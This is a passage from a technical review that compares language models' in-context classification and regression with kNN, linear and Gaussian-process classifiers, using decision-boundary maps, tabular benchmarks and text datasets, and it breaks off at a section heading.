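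Real models may do something less extreme. Lutz and colleagues found that the examples themselves moved from layer to layer in small softmax transformers. Raj and Reddy (2026) show in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* that results from early layers can also determine what later layers read. They trained small linear-attention transformers with feed-forward layers on regression problems whose true weights came from the branches of a tree. The early layers roughly identified which branch applied and stored the result in a function vector, and later layers collected information relevant to that branch. Swapping internal vectors between prompts confirmed that the stored result controlled what the later layers collected. A simple rule fitted to the last layer would not capture any of this selection.

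How much the examples reshape the representations may also depend on the task. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that in Gemma-2 models, the path through successive representations consistently straightened as context accumulated in ordinary text and grid-based tasks. Few-shot prompts did not show this pattern consistently.

A more revealing comparison would give the six learners vectors that the model computed for each sentence separately, with no examples in the prompt. If the prototype rule still fitted best, the model's whole procedure would resemble comparison with class averages. If 1-NN or ridge regression fitted better, the prototype rule would describe only the last step of that procedure. Tests on inputs with known coordinates avoid part of this difficulty, because the distances and boundaries are fixed before the model processes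 the inputs.

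## Tests on points in a plane

When inputs are points in a plane, a researcher can draw a model's whole decision boundary. The researcher writes labelled points into a prompt as pairs of numbers, asks the model to label every point on a regular grid, and colours the grid by the answers. Any ordinary classifier can produce a map from the same examples, so the researcher can compare the two maps cell by cell.

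For the seven-point prompt, the prototype rule and logistic regression each divide the map with one straight line. 1-NN assigns label A to the lower left and to a triangle inside B's region, with corners at (4.25, 4.25), (6.5, 5) and (5, 6.5), because the A example at (5.5, 5.5) is the closest example to every point in that triangle. On a 1-NN map, every separate patch of colour contains at least one example with that label. If a model's map has a patch with no such example, the model is not using 1-NN, at least not with ordinary distance in the plane.

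### Fragmented maps

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover introduced this method for language models in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024). They tested open-weight Llama and Mistral models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each prompt listed pairs of whole numbers labelled "Foo" or "Bar" and asked for the label of one new pair, so a 50 × 50 map took 2,500 prompts. The examples formed two separable clusters, a circle inside a larger circle, or two interlocking half-moons.

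With 128 examples, all the models produced fragmented maps, even when a straight line could separate the classes. Moving a point slightly could change its label, and moving it slightly further could change it back. The classical classifiers plotted for comparison, including 5-NN, had much smoother boundaries on separable data. For the open-weight models, at least, the researchers read off the more probable label directly instead of sampling one, so the fragments were not sampling noise.

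This fragmentation was hard to detect from accuracy. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B became more accurate on held-out points with more examples, about as fast as a support vector machine and a small neural network, two standard classifiers. But Llama2-7B's map stayed fragmented when the researchers increased the number of examples from 8 to 256.

The maps also changed with details that don't affect an ordinary classifier. Llama3-8B produced a different map for each of five orderings of the same 32 examples. Swapping the class names "Foo" and "Bar" flipped some predictions, which suggests that even these nearly meaningless words have associations from pretraining. Reducing the precision of Llama2-7B's weights from 8 bits to 4 changed the predicted labels immediately around some examples, mostly where the 8-bit model had rated the two classes about equally likely. 1-NN always gives the points right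 next to an example that example's label, so the 4-bit model was not using 1-NN there.

These results count against exact versions of both kNN and linear classification, but they don't show which is closer to what the models do. Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye and did not measure how often a model agreed with each classifier. They also reduced each text in six language datasets to two coordinates and found similar irregular maps. Llama3-8B saw only the coordinates, so this was another test on points in a plane, not on text.

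### Which fine-tuning smoothed the maps

Fine-tuning a model on the 128 examples themselves left its map fragmented, but fine-tuning on many other classification problems helped. Zhao and colleagues generated 1,000 such problems with linear, circular or moon-shaped boundaries, and trained Llama models to predict labels from the preceding examples. They then tested the models on problems with different settings, such as classes that were closer together.

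Training the attention layers or the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network) made the maps smoother. Training only the output layer, which converts the final vector into token probabilities, helped much less. In another experiment, the researchers froze the transformer's layers and added a small network that took in the raw numbers instead of their text. This also smoothed the maps, and did so more than adding only a new output network. At least part of the raggedness therefore seems to come from how models represent and compare numbers before they choose a label.

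Llama3-8B also improved on circles, half-moons and problems with three or four classes after training only on linear two-class problems. The improvement on circles suggests that it learned more than how to fit a straight line, which should fail on that task. It may have learned a better measure of similarity between points, which would help on all these tasks, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

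### A close match to distance-based methods

Two years later, Garnelo and Czarnecki obtained much more orderly maps from Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model of early 2026. They used 20 tasks, including clusters, circles, moons, spirals, stripes and checkerboards. Each prompt contained 60 labelled points and 100 grid points to label, so a 20 × 20 map took four calls. They repeated this with the grid points in ten different orders and gave each cell its most frequent label.

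They then compared the result with 252 configured classifiers. The best match was a Gaussian process, which agreed with the model on 91.6% of cells, and the next four were also Gaussian processes. 1-NN agreed on 91.0%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, different classifiers matched best, but they were also all distance-based.

A Gaussian process predicts from similarity, on the assumption that nearby points tend to have similar values. In its simplest form, with labels written as 1 and −1, it scores a query by

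$$s(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,$$

where $k$ measures similarity, $K$ contains the similarities between the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the labels. A Gaussian process classifier adds a step that turns scores into probabilities. If $\alpha_i$ were simply $y_i$, this would be the weighted vote from kernel regression. The inverse matrix corrects the vote for examples that resemble one another, much as it corrected for correlated columns in ridge regression.

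For example, suppose the query is at 0 on a line, with one A example at −1 and two identical B examples at 1.2. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the A example has a weight of 0.61 and each B example 0.49, so adding up the weights for each label gives B. A Gaussian process with little assumed noise gives A, because the second B example adds almost no information.

The best-matching Gaussian process used a similarity measure called a Matérn kernel, with a length scale of 1, on columns rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Similarity is then 0.48 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.03 at 3, so distant examples have little direct influence. This locality depends on the kernel and its length scale. If $k$ is the plain dot product, the formula becomes ridge regression, whose boundary is a straight line.

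The difference between 91.6% and 91.0% is about 48 of the 8,000 cells, and the Gaussian process was the best of many candidates. This difference is not enough to tell whether the model copies the label of the nearest example or fits a smooth surface to many nearby ones.

### Did the tasks favour distance-based methods?

More than 70 of the 252 classifiers were linear, including versions of logistic regression, but the paper's text gives no agreement figure for the best of them. Even a low figure would be hard to interpret, because a linear classifier cannot solve most of the tasks. In the code that generates the data, two tasks are described as linear and three have round clusters, which straight boundaries can separate about as well as any others could. The other 15 need boundaries with curves, corners or several lines.

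In the XOR tasks, for instance, opposite quarters of a square have the same label, so no straight line can match the correct map on more than two thirds of the square. If a linear classifier matched an accurate model perfectly on the five suitable tasks and on two thirds of the cells in the other 15, its average agreement would be 75%. A distance-based method would score much higher, even if the model used a straight boundary wherever one was appropriate.

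The comparison is still informative because the 252 classifiers also included decision trees, boosted ensembles and neural networks, all of which can draw complicated boundaries, and Claude's predictions were closer to those of smooth or local distance-based methods. The model also seems to have made many mistakes on these tasks, so its agreement with 1-NN is stronger evidence of similarity than if both had simply been right.

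The evidence for those mistakes comes from a separate experiment on whether the model could explain itself. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 160 labelled points from each task and asked for labels for 40 new points, an explanation in words, and a formula for the rule it had used, all at once. They plotted the formula's boundary and compared it with the true one.

| Predictions | Stated rule | Number of tasks |
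|---|---|---|
| Match the data | Matches the data | 6 |
| Match the data | Does not match the data | 4 |
| Do not match the data | Does not match the data | 10 |

So the model failed to recover the pattern on half the tasks, even with 160 examples. If it did no better in the mapping experiment, its average agreement of 91% with 1-NN would be hard to explain by both methods often being right. With two labels and independent errors, two methods that are each 80% accurate would agree only 68% of the time. This inference is tentative because the two experiments used different prompts and the researchers judged the matches in the table by eye. Measuring error consistency on each task would give firmer evidence.

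The model's stated rules are poor evidence about how it classifies. In four tasks, it predicted well but described a different boundary. The request may have contributed to this by requiring a compact formula in the two coordinates. A straight line has a short formula, but a nearest-neighbour rule would have to list all 160 examples. If the model was comparing points by similarity, it could not easily express this in the required form and would naturally have given a plausible but incorrect formula.

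Tasks with linear boundaries would distinguish the candidates better, especially if some points were mislabelled. 1-NN and logistic regression would produce nearly the same map of two well-separated, correctly labelled clusters, but mislabelled points would create pockets only in the 1-NN map. The linear task with overlapping classes already comes close to this test, but an average over 20 tasks doesn't show what the model did on that one.

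### Whether the two studies conflict

Zhao and colleagues saw fragmented maps where Garnelo and Czarnecki saw maps much like those of 1-NN. The experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Garnelo and Czarnecki |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama and Mistral (1.3 to 13 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6, with a check on Qwen3-235B |
| Examples per prompt | 8 to 256 | 60 |
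| Grid | 50 × 50 | 20 × 20 |
| Queries per prompt | 1 | 100 |
| How each cell got its label | One answer | Majority over ten query orders |
| Measure | Smoothness, judged by eye | Agreement with 252 classifiers |

The newer models are probably part of the explanation. GPT-4o was among the strongest models available in 2024 and still produced fragmented maps, but it is well behind Claude Opus 4.6. The prompts may also matter, because a model that labels 100 points in one reply has its earlier labels in context and may label later points consistently with them.

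Majority voting also removes most isolated errors. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority vote over ten maps would reduce the share of wrong cells from about 20% to about 2%. Voting would not have removed everything that Zhao and colleagues observed, because Garnelo and Czarnecki changed only the order of the queries, so any distortion due to the order of the examples could survive in all ten maps.

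The measures could also give different impressions of the same map. On a 20 × 20 grid, 91% agreement leaves about 35 cells in disagreement. A boundary across the grid passes through at least 20 cells, so a map could reach 91% with a very ragged boundary. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude differed from the Gaussian process mostly near boundaries and in ambiguous areas. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, but someone would need to run the same model under both protocols to tell how much of the difference is due to the models.

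### Rows, columns and the diagonal

A more controlled experiment shows a pattern in some of the irregularities. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had Llama3-8B classify pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, with a straight boundary between the two classes, "Baz" and "Rud". They either put up to 200 examples per class in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples, then tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs.

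The two methods were about equally accurate at each number of examples, and both labelled nearly all the examples themselves correctly, but they made different errors. With few examples in the prompt, the model tended to give an example's label to other points in the same row or column, which share one of its two numbers. It also favoured a boundary near the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, as if the task were to say which number is larger. Both tendencies were still detectable with 200 examples per class.

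The researchers rotated the true boundary and found that accuracy was highest when it was horizontal, vertical or diagonal. The line that best fitted the model's answers was too steep when the true angle was 30 degrees and too shallow when it was 60 degrees, so both errors were towards the diagonal. Fine-tuned models also did better when the true boundary was horizontal, vertical or diagonal, but their own boundaries were pulled less strongly towards the diagonal.

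Neither textbook classifier explains this. Nothing in logistic regression favours the diagonal. 1-NN makes most of its errors near the boundary, and the longest straight boundary across a square is a diagonal, so 1-NN should if anything do worse there. The pull towards the diagonal resembles linear classification, but with a line that comes partly from pretraining. The spread along rows and columns is closer to nearest-neighbour lookup with an unusual measure of distance. By ordinary distance, (34, 41) is much closer to (35, 42) than to (34, 90), but the shared 34 may matter more to a model that matches tokens.

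Independent evidence indicates that models measure similarity between numbers in an unusual way. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. It compared the ratings with two distances. One was the difference in size on a roughly logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are further apart than 80 and 90. The other was the number of digit changes, insertions or deletions needed to turn one number into the other.

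The number 331 is closer to 357 than to 231 in size, but closer to 231 in digits. Together, the two distances accounted for 73% of the variation in the ratings, on average. Size alone accounted for 61% and digits alone for 21%. Telling the models that the inputs were integers reduced the influence of the digits but did not remove it.

If a model uses a similar mixture when it compares points, its nearest neighbours will sometimes differ from those on the map. Even a perfect 1-NN rule could then produce patches that contain no example of their own label. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the maps became smoother with a new input network that bypassed the digits. But Marjieh and colleagues asked for ratings of single numbers, and no one has shown that the same measure determines the labels in a classification prompt. A direct test would check whether 1-NN agrees better with the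 model's labels when it uses the model's own similarity ratings to measure distance.

Confavreux and colleagues also found a case in which Llama3-8B ignored the points. When the examples strictly alternated between the two classes, starting with class 1, the model continued the alternation and labelled every query class 1, including points that the prompt had labelled class 2. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. The researchers suggest that the model selects among several procedures, including pattern matching, number comparison and linear classification, depending on the prompt.

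Most of these tendencies also appeared in other settings. Qwen3-8B and Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters showed similar row, column and diagonal patterns, although several newer or larger models were less accurate than Llama3-8B. The tendencies were weaker when the researchers replaced the numbers with adjectives ranging from "abysmal" to "amazing". They also occurred in an XOR version of the task, which the model learned more slowly.

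Fine-tuning Llama3-8B on the linear task grouped its internal vectors for different queries into two clusters, one per label. When the examples were given in the prompt instead, the vectors varied much more. Queries that repeated an example had noticeably similar vectors, whatever their labels, so the model's internal state apparently encodes whether a query is among the examples. That is consistent with lookup, but the analysis was correlational, so it did not show that the model's answers depend on this information.

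### Predicting numbers instead of labels

A model that copies the closest example should do so for numerical outputs too. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, using random functions of one to four inputs. They gave each model up to 49 noisy input-output pairs and asked for the output at a new input. Their upper reference for the model's error was the expected error of 1-NN, which only copies the closest example's output. Their lower reference was the error of a Gaussian process with the same kind of similarity measure used to generate the functions.

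Three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, had errors well below the 1-NN reference and usually close to the Gaussian process's. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models were not simply recalling earlier outputs. The Gemma models did less well than the Qwen-3 models but were still reasonably good. Among the Llama models, only the 70-billion-parameter one ever beat 1-NN, and only occasionally. The Mistral models performed very poorly.

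The 1-NN reference is also easier to beat than it sounds. According to the paper, the functions and the noise both had a variance of 0.001. Even if the closest example were in the same place as the query, 1-NN would copy that example's noise, and the correct answer has noise of its own, so the average squared error would be 0.002. Always answering zero, the average value of the functions, gives the same error, so 1-NN can't do better than a constant guess with these settings. Averaging five examples at the query's location would reduce the error to 0.0012, so a local method that averaged over several neighbours could easily beat 1-NN.

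The Qwen-3 results are evidence against copying a single neighbour, but not against local averaging, because the Gaussian process used as the lower reference is also a similarity-based method. A low error also doesn't show that a model makes the same predictions as a Gaussian process, so the researchers calculated how probable the models' answers were under Gaussian processes that assumed rougher or smoother functions.

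For functions of one input, the roughest assumption about the function fitted the models' predictions best. The method favours rough functions because they allow a wider range of answers, so the apparent match with the fragmented maps may come from this bias. When Akata and colleagues applied the method to predictions from a Gaussian process that assumed smooth functions, it identified those as rough too. After a partial correction, smoother assumptions fitted Qwen-3 better in some cases, although the models still seemed to make predictions as if similarity fell off quickly with distance.

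Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on smooth functions brought its errors closer to those of the Gaussian process. Training on other classification problems had similarly smoothed the Llama models' maps. The untuned Qwen-3 models had about the same error on functions of four inputs as on functions of one. Their answers for functions of three or four inputs fitted the smoothest assumption best, so how local the predictions look can depend on the number of inputs, even within one model family.

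## Tests on data with many input columns

Akata and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy between one input and four, but real tables usually have more columns, and a table of patients or loan applicants can have dozens. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Claude Opus 4.6 on data with up to 64 columns. With two columns, its predictions had closely resembled those of 1-NN. As they added columns, its accuracy fell and its predictions stopped resembling those of any classical method they tried.

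### Removing memorised tables

The researchers started with 19 small datasets, 17 well-known real ones and two synthetic ones. Each prompt contained 80% of a dataset's rows as examples and the other 20% as queries, in comma-separated text. The column headings were numbers, so they didn't show what the columns meant. The model had no tools and had to label all the queries in one reply.

Textbooks and tutorials have reproduced the real tables for decades, so a model may know the labels from pretraining. To test for this, Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every example of one class from the prompt and used rows of that class as queries. A classical method cannot predict a label that is missing from its examples, so all eight tested scored zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for tables of breast tumours and iris flowers, and to a large extent for tables of wines and banknotes.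 They excluded these four tables, along with four others on which no classical method beat majority guessing (always answering with the most common class). That left nine real tables, with 4 to 60 columns, and the two synthetic datasets, with 32 columns each.

This test may exclude too many tables. A model could infer that queries unlike any of the examples belong to a missing class, especially as the instructions mentioned both class 0 and class 1. That would be easiest when the classes are far apart, so some of the excluded tables may have been easy for the model rather than familiar.

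Memorisation can inflate results in this field, though. *The Illusion of Generalization* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model with extra training on tables, using 165 datasets. On tasks with two classes or ordinary categories, the model's median gain over always guessing the most common class was close to zero. Many of the datasets on which it did best had leaked into its training data, some of them completely.

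### Four explanations that failed

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested four common explanations for why language models do badly on tables. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 means the accuracy of always guessing the most common class and 1 means the accuracy of the best classical method on the unmodified data.

| Suspected cause | What they changed | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | Moved one class away from another in five steps, until a flat boundary separated them | Small improvement, to about 40% of the way from majority guessing to full accuracy |
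| Text format of the table | Included the correct label as one of the columns | Near-perfect accuracy, even with 60 columns |
| Long numbers | Rounded to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect |
| Too many queries per reply | Split the queries into halves or quarters | Average score of 0.42 for the full set, then 0.41 and 0.41 |

The first experiment is the most relevant to the choice between classifiers. The researchers moved the classes apart along the line joining their averages, so the boundary that finally separates them is perpendicular to that line, as is the prototype rule's boundary. All the classical methods, including logistic regression and kNN, succeeded when the classes were fully separated, and logistic regression gained about four times as much from the separation as Claude did. A model that used any of the three candidate rules competently should have succeeded too.

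The second experiment shows that Claude can find one decisive column among many. But Claude did not need to combine evidence from several columns, which distance calculations and linear classifiers usually do.

The other two results are less conclusive. Rounding makes numbers shorter, but the model still reads them as strings of digits, so it may still compare them partly by their digits, as Marjieh and colleagues found with whole numbers. Even the quarter-sized batches contained roughly 8 to 35 queries, and the researchers never tested asking for one label at a time.

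### Spreading the same information over more columns

To vary the number of columns, the researchers replaced the original columns with new ones, each a randomly weighted sum of all the originals. They made versions of each dataset with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the original number of columns, then gave the same versions to Claude and the eight classical methods.

Claude was the only one of the nine methods whose accuracy fell as columns were added. Its score dropped by an average of 0.009 per column, while the classical methods' scores stayed flat or rose by up to 0.012. With 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class, although only six of the 11 datasets had enough columns for this test. The pooled correlation between Claude's score and the number of columns was weak (−0.21), so the number of columns explains little of the variation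 between individual results.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence. The researchers converted each of their 20 two-dimensional tasks into versions with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 columns. If a point has coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$, each new column $j$ contains $a_jx_1+b_jx_2$, where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are random weights. Even 64 columns therefore contain no more information than the original two. As the number of columns grew, the accuracy of the classical methods again held steady or improved, while Claude's again fell rapidly.

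Neither kNN nor linear classification predicts this drop. Suppose two points differ by $\Delta_1$ in the first coordinate and $\Delta_2$ in the second. If the weights are uniformly random between −1 and 1, the squared distance between the points over $d$ new columns is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}(a_j\Delta_1+b_j\Delta_2)^2\approx\frac d3\left(\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2\right)$$

when $d$ is large. This is the old squared distance multiplied by a constant, so the nearest neighbours hardly change, and 1-NN gives almost the same labels with 64 columns as with two. Linear boundaries also survive, because any weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is also a weighted sum of the new columns.

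So the method that made Claude resemble 1-NN on two-column data was not a general procedure for comparing rows of any width. Claude could have kept much of its accuracy by reading two of the columns and ignoring the rest. Small errors in comparing individual numbers don't easily explain the drop, because such errors, if independent, would tend to cancel out over 64 columns that all describe the same point. It seems more likely that the model fails to combine the columns properly, but the experiment can't show where inside the network this happens.

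The choice of random weights could also matter. The paper describes the weights as uniform but doesn't give their range. If they ran from 0 to 1, the new columns would tend to rise and fall together. For a table with many independent columns of equal spread, the correlation between two new columns would average about 0.75, and distances would depend mainly on the sum of the old columns. The kNN baselines handled the same data, so Claude differs from kNN either way. But if the new columns were this strongly correlated, that may have caused some of the performance loss attributed to the number of columns.

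### Why the best match was only 64.8%

Garnelo and Czarnecki also compared Claude's labels on the 11 datasets with those of their 252 configured classifiers. The best match agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of queries, compared with 91.6% on data with two input columns. The 252 included many versions of kNN and logistic regression, so neither method could have matched Claude closely.

The ranking is weak evidence of which method came closest, because the top 30 classifiers all agreed with Claude between 64.0% and 64.8% of the time. In the experiment on queries per reply, Claude's accuracy was 64.3%, so a list of the correct labels would have agreed with it about that often. A classifier could therefore reach the top of the ranking largely by being accurate. The closest matches included shallow random forests (which average the votes of many small decision trees) and Gaussian processes in which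 similarity falls off slowly with distance.

The researchers then tested whether Claude might be acting like an ordinary classifier that defaults to the most common class more often as the number of columns grows. They replaced some of each classifier's predictions with the most common class, with a probability that depended on the number of columns, and tuned this probability to match Claude as closely as possible. This raised agreement with Claude by at most 0.64 percentage points.

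This rules out only the possibility that the model sometimes falls back on the most common class. Suppose a model follows 1-NN on 30% of queries and otherwise picks at random between two equally common labels. It would agree with 1-NN on $0.3+0.7\times0.5=65\%$ of queries, and replacing some of 1-NN's predictions with the most common class would not improve the match. Garnelo and Czarnecki acknowledge that the model may have been guessing in some more structured way.

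Interpreting the 64.8% would require knowing how often Claude gives the same answer to a repeated prompt, because no classifier can reliably match answers that vary at random. The researchers used majority votes over ten runs to label the plane, but for the tables they used one answer per query, with the model's usual random sampling switched on. This difference may explain some of the fall from 91.6% to 64.8%.

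### One model and one reply

The evidence for the collapse comes from a single model. The researchers tested Qwen3-235B only on data with two input columns, and nobody appears to have repeated the many-column experiments on a model newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Cost is one obstacle. Çelik and Purucker report in *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?* that no exhaustive benchmark of language models on tables exists, partly because the runs are expensive and the public datasets may already be in the models' training data.

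The model also had to do most of the computation without writing it down. In the synthetic dataset with a linear boundary, each prompt had 120 examples and 30 queries, all with 32 columns. Running 1-NN step by step would take $120\times30\times32=115{,}200$ subtractions, but the reply could contain at most 16,000 tokens. Letting the model run code would remove this limit, but the experiment would then test its programming rather than its in-context learning.

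The study also involves a commercial interest. It recommends models built specifically for tables, which Garnelo's employer, Fundamental Technologies, develops. The two researchers also wrote the company's white paper, *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data*. The study gives the exact prompt, the code for the synthetic data and the settings of every classifier, so others can check the results.

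### When a retriever finds the neighbours

Wang and colleagues saw no such collapse on tables with 6 to 57 columns. On Spambase, a table of emails with 57 columns, Gemma3-27B and distance-weighted kNN gave the same label to 93.8% of queries. Two classifiers with the same accuracies would agree on about 83% if their errors were independent. The error consistency between Gemma3-27B and kNN is about 0.63, which is substantial.

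This doesn't contradict the results for Claude, because the model did not have to find the neighbours. A separate program selected the eight nearest rows, and the prompt listed them from nearest to farthest, with that order stated. The model could have answered from the eight labels without comparing any numbers. Wide tables may therefore be a problem mainly when the model has to work out which rows are similar.

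When the eight neighbours were split evenly between two classes, however, three of the four models were more accurate than weighted kNN, with Gemma3-27B ahead by 3.6 percentage points. In those cases they must have used something other than label counts, such as the values in the rows or the names of the columns. When five, six or seven neighbours agreed, kNN was more accurate than all four models, because the models more often overrode a correct vote than corrected a wrong one. They also did worse than kNN on evenly split queries whose neighbours were unusually distant.

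### Linear tasks with many columns

Language models can do well on linear problems with few columns. In one example from *From Words to Numbers* (2024), where only one of two columns was informative, Claude 3 predicted numbers almost as accurately as linear regression and much more accurately than a random forest.

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) included a linear classification task with many numerical inputs and used nearest neighbours as a baseline. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as evidence that language models imitate nearest neighbours.

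A task like this is useful because the candidates differ greatly in accuracy on it. For Garnelo and Czarnecki's linear dataset, with 120 examples and 32 independent columns, a rough calculation gives an accuracy of about 65% for 1-NN and 82% for the prototype rule. With so many columns, even the nearest example is far away and often lies on the other side of the boundary. The prototype rule averages each class, so it uses all the examples to estimate the boundary's direction. A model that only matches kNN on such a task is making poor use of the linear pattern, though it is not necessarily using kNN.

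### Models with different kinds of training

Dong and colleagues compared several models on about 30 tables with the column names removed. They also continued training Qwen-2.5-7B on about three million synthetic tables with 5 to 50 columns, producing MachineLearningLM, which has the same architecture. Early in this training, the targets were labels that a random forest had predicted correctly. The table gives accuracy with 512 examples, on average and on three of the datasets. The kNN baseline here takes a distance-weighted vote of eight neighbours.

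| | Average | TwoNorm | RingNorm | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 71.1% | 97.0% | 58.6% | 64.7% |
| Random forest | 77.7% | 95.9% | 93.5% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.5% | 87.6% | 74.5% | 41.2% |
| o3-mini | 58.8% | 93.1% | 75.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.1% | 74.9% | 69.3% | 32.4% |
| MachineLearningLM | 75.3% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 72.9% |

On Vehicle, which has 18 columns and four classes, o3-mini did little better than random guessing. But it scored 93.1% on TwoNorm, which has 20 columns in its standard definition, so a large number of columns does not always lead to low accuracy. The two classes in TwoNorm have the same spread, but one tends to have higher values in every column. A model could therefore do well by judging whether a row's numbers are high or low overall, which is close to the prototype rule.

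RingNorm, which also has 20 columns in its standard definition, distinguishes kNN from linear classification better. One class is centred on the origin, with a variance of 4 in each column. The other is centred 2 units from the origin, with a variance of 1 in each column. For a query from the more widely spread class, the average squared distance is 160 to examples of its own class but only 104 to examples of the other. Most of its nearest neighbours therefore have the wrong label, which explains why kNN scores only 58.6%. The best possible linear classifier would be right about 77% of the time.

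GPT-5-mini and o3-mini both scored about 75% on RingNorm, much closer to the linear limit than to kNN's accuracy. This is evidence that, on this table, they were not running kNN over all the columns. It is weaker evidence for linear classification, because Dong and colleagues compared only accuracy, not individual predictions. MachineLearningLM's 96.0% is too high for either kNN or a linear classifier on the raw columns.

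MachineLearningLM is an ordinary language model with additional training, so the transformer architecture does not prevent good performance on tables like these. But Dong and colleagues don't break down their results by number of columns, so it is unclear whether the training removed the kind of decline seen in Claude or improved accuracy at every width. They also didn't include logistic regression as a baseline.

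### What column names add

The experiments on Claude and MachineLearningLM deliberately left out the column names, but most real tables have them. In *Learning vs Retrieval*, Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2025) tested how much these names help. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to predict used-car prices, insurance costs and chances of university admission from one to three columns. One version of the prompt used the real column names, and another used labels such as "Feature 1".

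Real column names helped most with 10 examples, when the language models generally beat both ridge regression and a random forest. With 100 examples, the named and anonymous versions performed about equally well. Unrelated names, such as "Married" for a column about smoking, gave the same results as anonymous ones, so the benefit came from what the names meant. But the models also learned from the examples. With real names but random numbers as outputs, their predictions got worse as the number of examples increased.

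Models may still use prior knowledge when the column names are removed. Without the names, predictions generally improved with each added column, but the size of the improvement did not match how informative the column was. Nafar and colleagues suspect the models partly recognised the numbers themselves from pretraining. The exception was the admissions data, which they considered the least likely to be familiar.

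Column names make no difference to kNN or logistic regression, which use only the values. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) found that changing variable names alone could alter the size of a language model's prediction error by as much as 82%. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) reports that language models given no examples became substantially less accurate on two tables when the prompt left out the column names and the task description.

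One of those tables was Spambase, where Gemma3-27B's predictions had often matched those of kNN. The model might have classified some of those emails correctly from their column names and values, without using the neighbouring examples. Repeating the comparison with anonymised column names and the same eight neighbours would show how much of the agreement depends on the examples.

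## Tests on text: agreement with classifiers given the same examples

Narnoli and Surdeanu made the most direct comparison so far between language models and the two kinds of classifier. They gave the same labelled texts to kNN, logistic regression and three language models, then compared the labels each assigned to new texts. The language models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, all modest by 2026 standards.

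The six datasets differ in how well a text's label can be predicted from similar texts. AG News and News Category contain news labelled by topic. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment, and SemEval-2019 contains social media posts labelled in much the same way, with extra labels for neutral and irrelevant posts. Implicit Prompts labels texts as offensive or not, and AuTexTification labels them as written by a person or a machine.

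For each query, the researchers used Sentence-BERT, a small model that turns texts into vectors, to find the 1, 10, 20 or 30 most similar training texts. The prompt listed these texts with their labels and named the permitted answers. kNN took a majority vote among the same examples, and the researchers fitted a new logistic regression to them for every query.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini with 10 examples. The last two columns cover only 50 queries per dataset because the paper reports kappas for logistic regression only on that sample. The share of identical labels combines the paper's separate figures for prompts whose examples all share the same label and prompts with mixed labels.

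| Dataset | Accuracy of kNN | Accuracy of logistic regression | Accuracy of GPT-4o-mini | Same label as kNN | Kappa with kNN, all queries | Kappa with kNN, 50 queries | Kappa with logistic regression, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 91% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| News Category | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 84% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| SST-2 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 72% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
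| Implicit Prompts | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 93% | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| SemEval-2019 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 49% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| AuTexTification | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 56% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

On AG News, GPT-4o-mini and kNN agree more than their accuracies alone would explain. Their kappa is 0.87, while two classifiers with the same accuracies and independent errors would have a kappa of about 0.72. On SST-2 their kappa is 0.44, not much higher than the 0.37 that independent errors would produce. Error consistency there is only about 0.10, so knowing that kNN got a sentence wrong barely helps predict whether GPT-4o-mini did.

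The two corrections for chance give very different results for Implicit Prompts. Kappa is only 0.33, because kNN and GPT-4o-mini both call nearly every text offensive, which puts chance agreement at about 0.89. Error consistency is about 0.79, because two classifiers with the same default answer make the same mistakes. Neither figure is much evidence of how the model treats a borderline text. The kappa of 0.67 for News Category looks like an error, since 84% agreement with ten reasonably balanced labels should give about 0.8.

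### How large the advantage for kNN is

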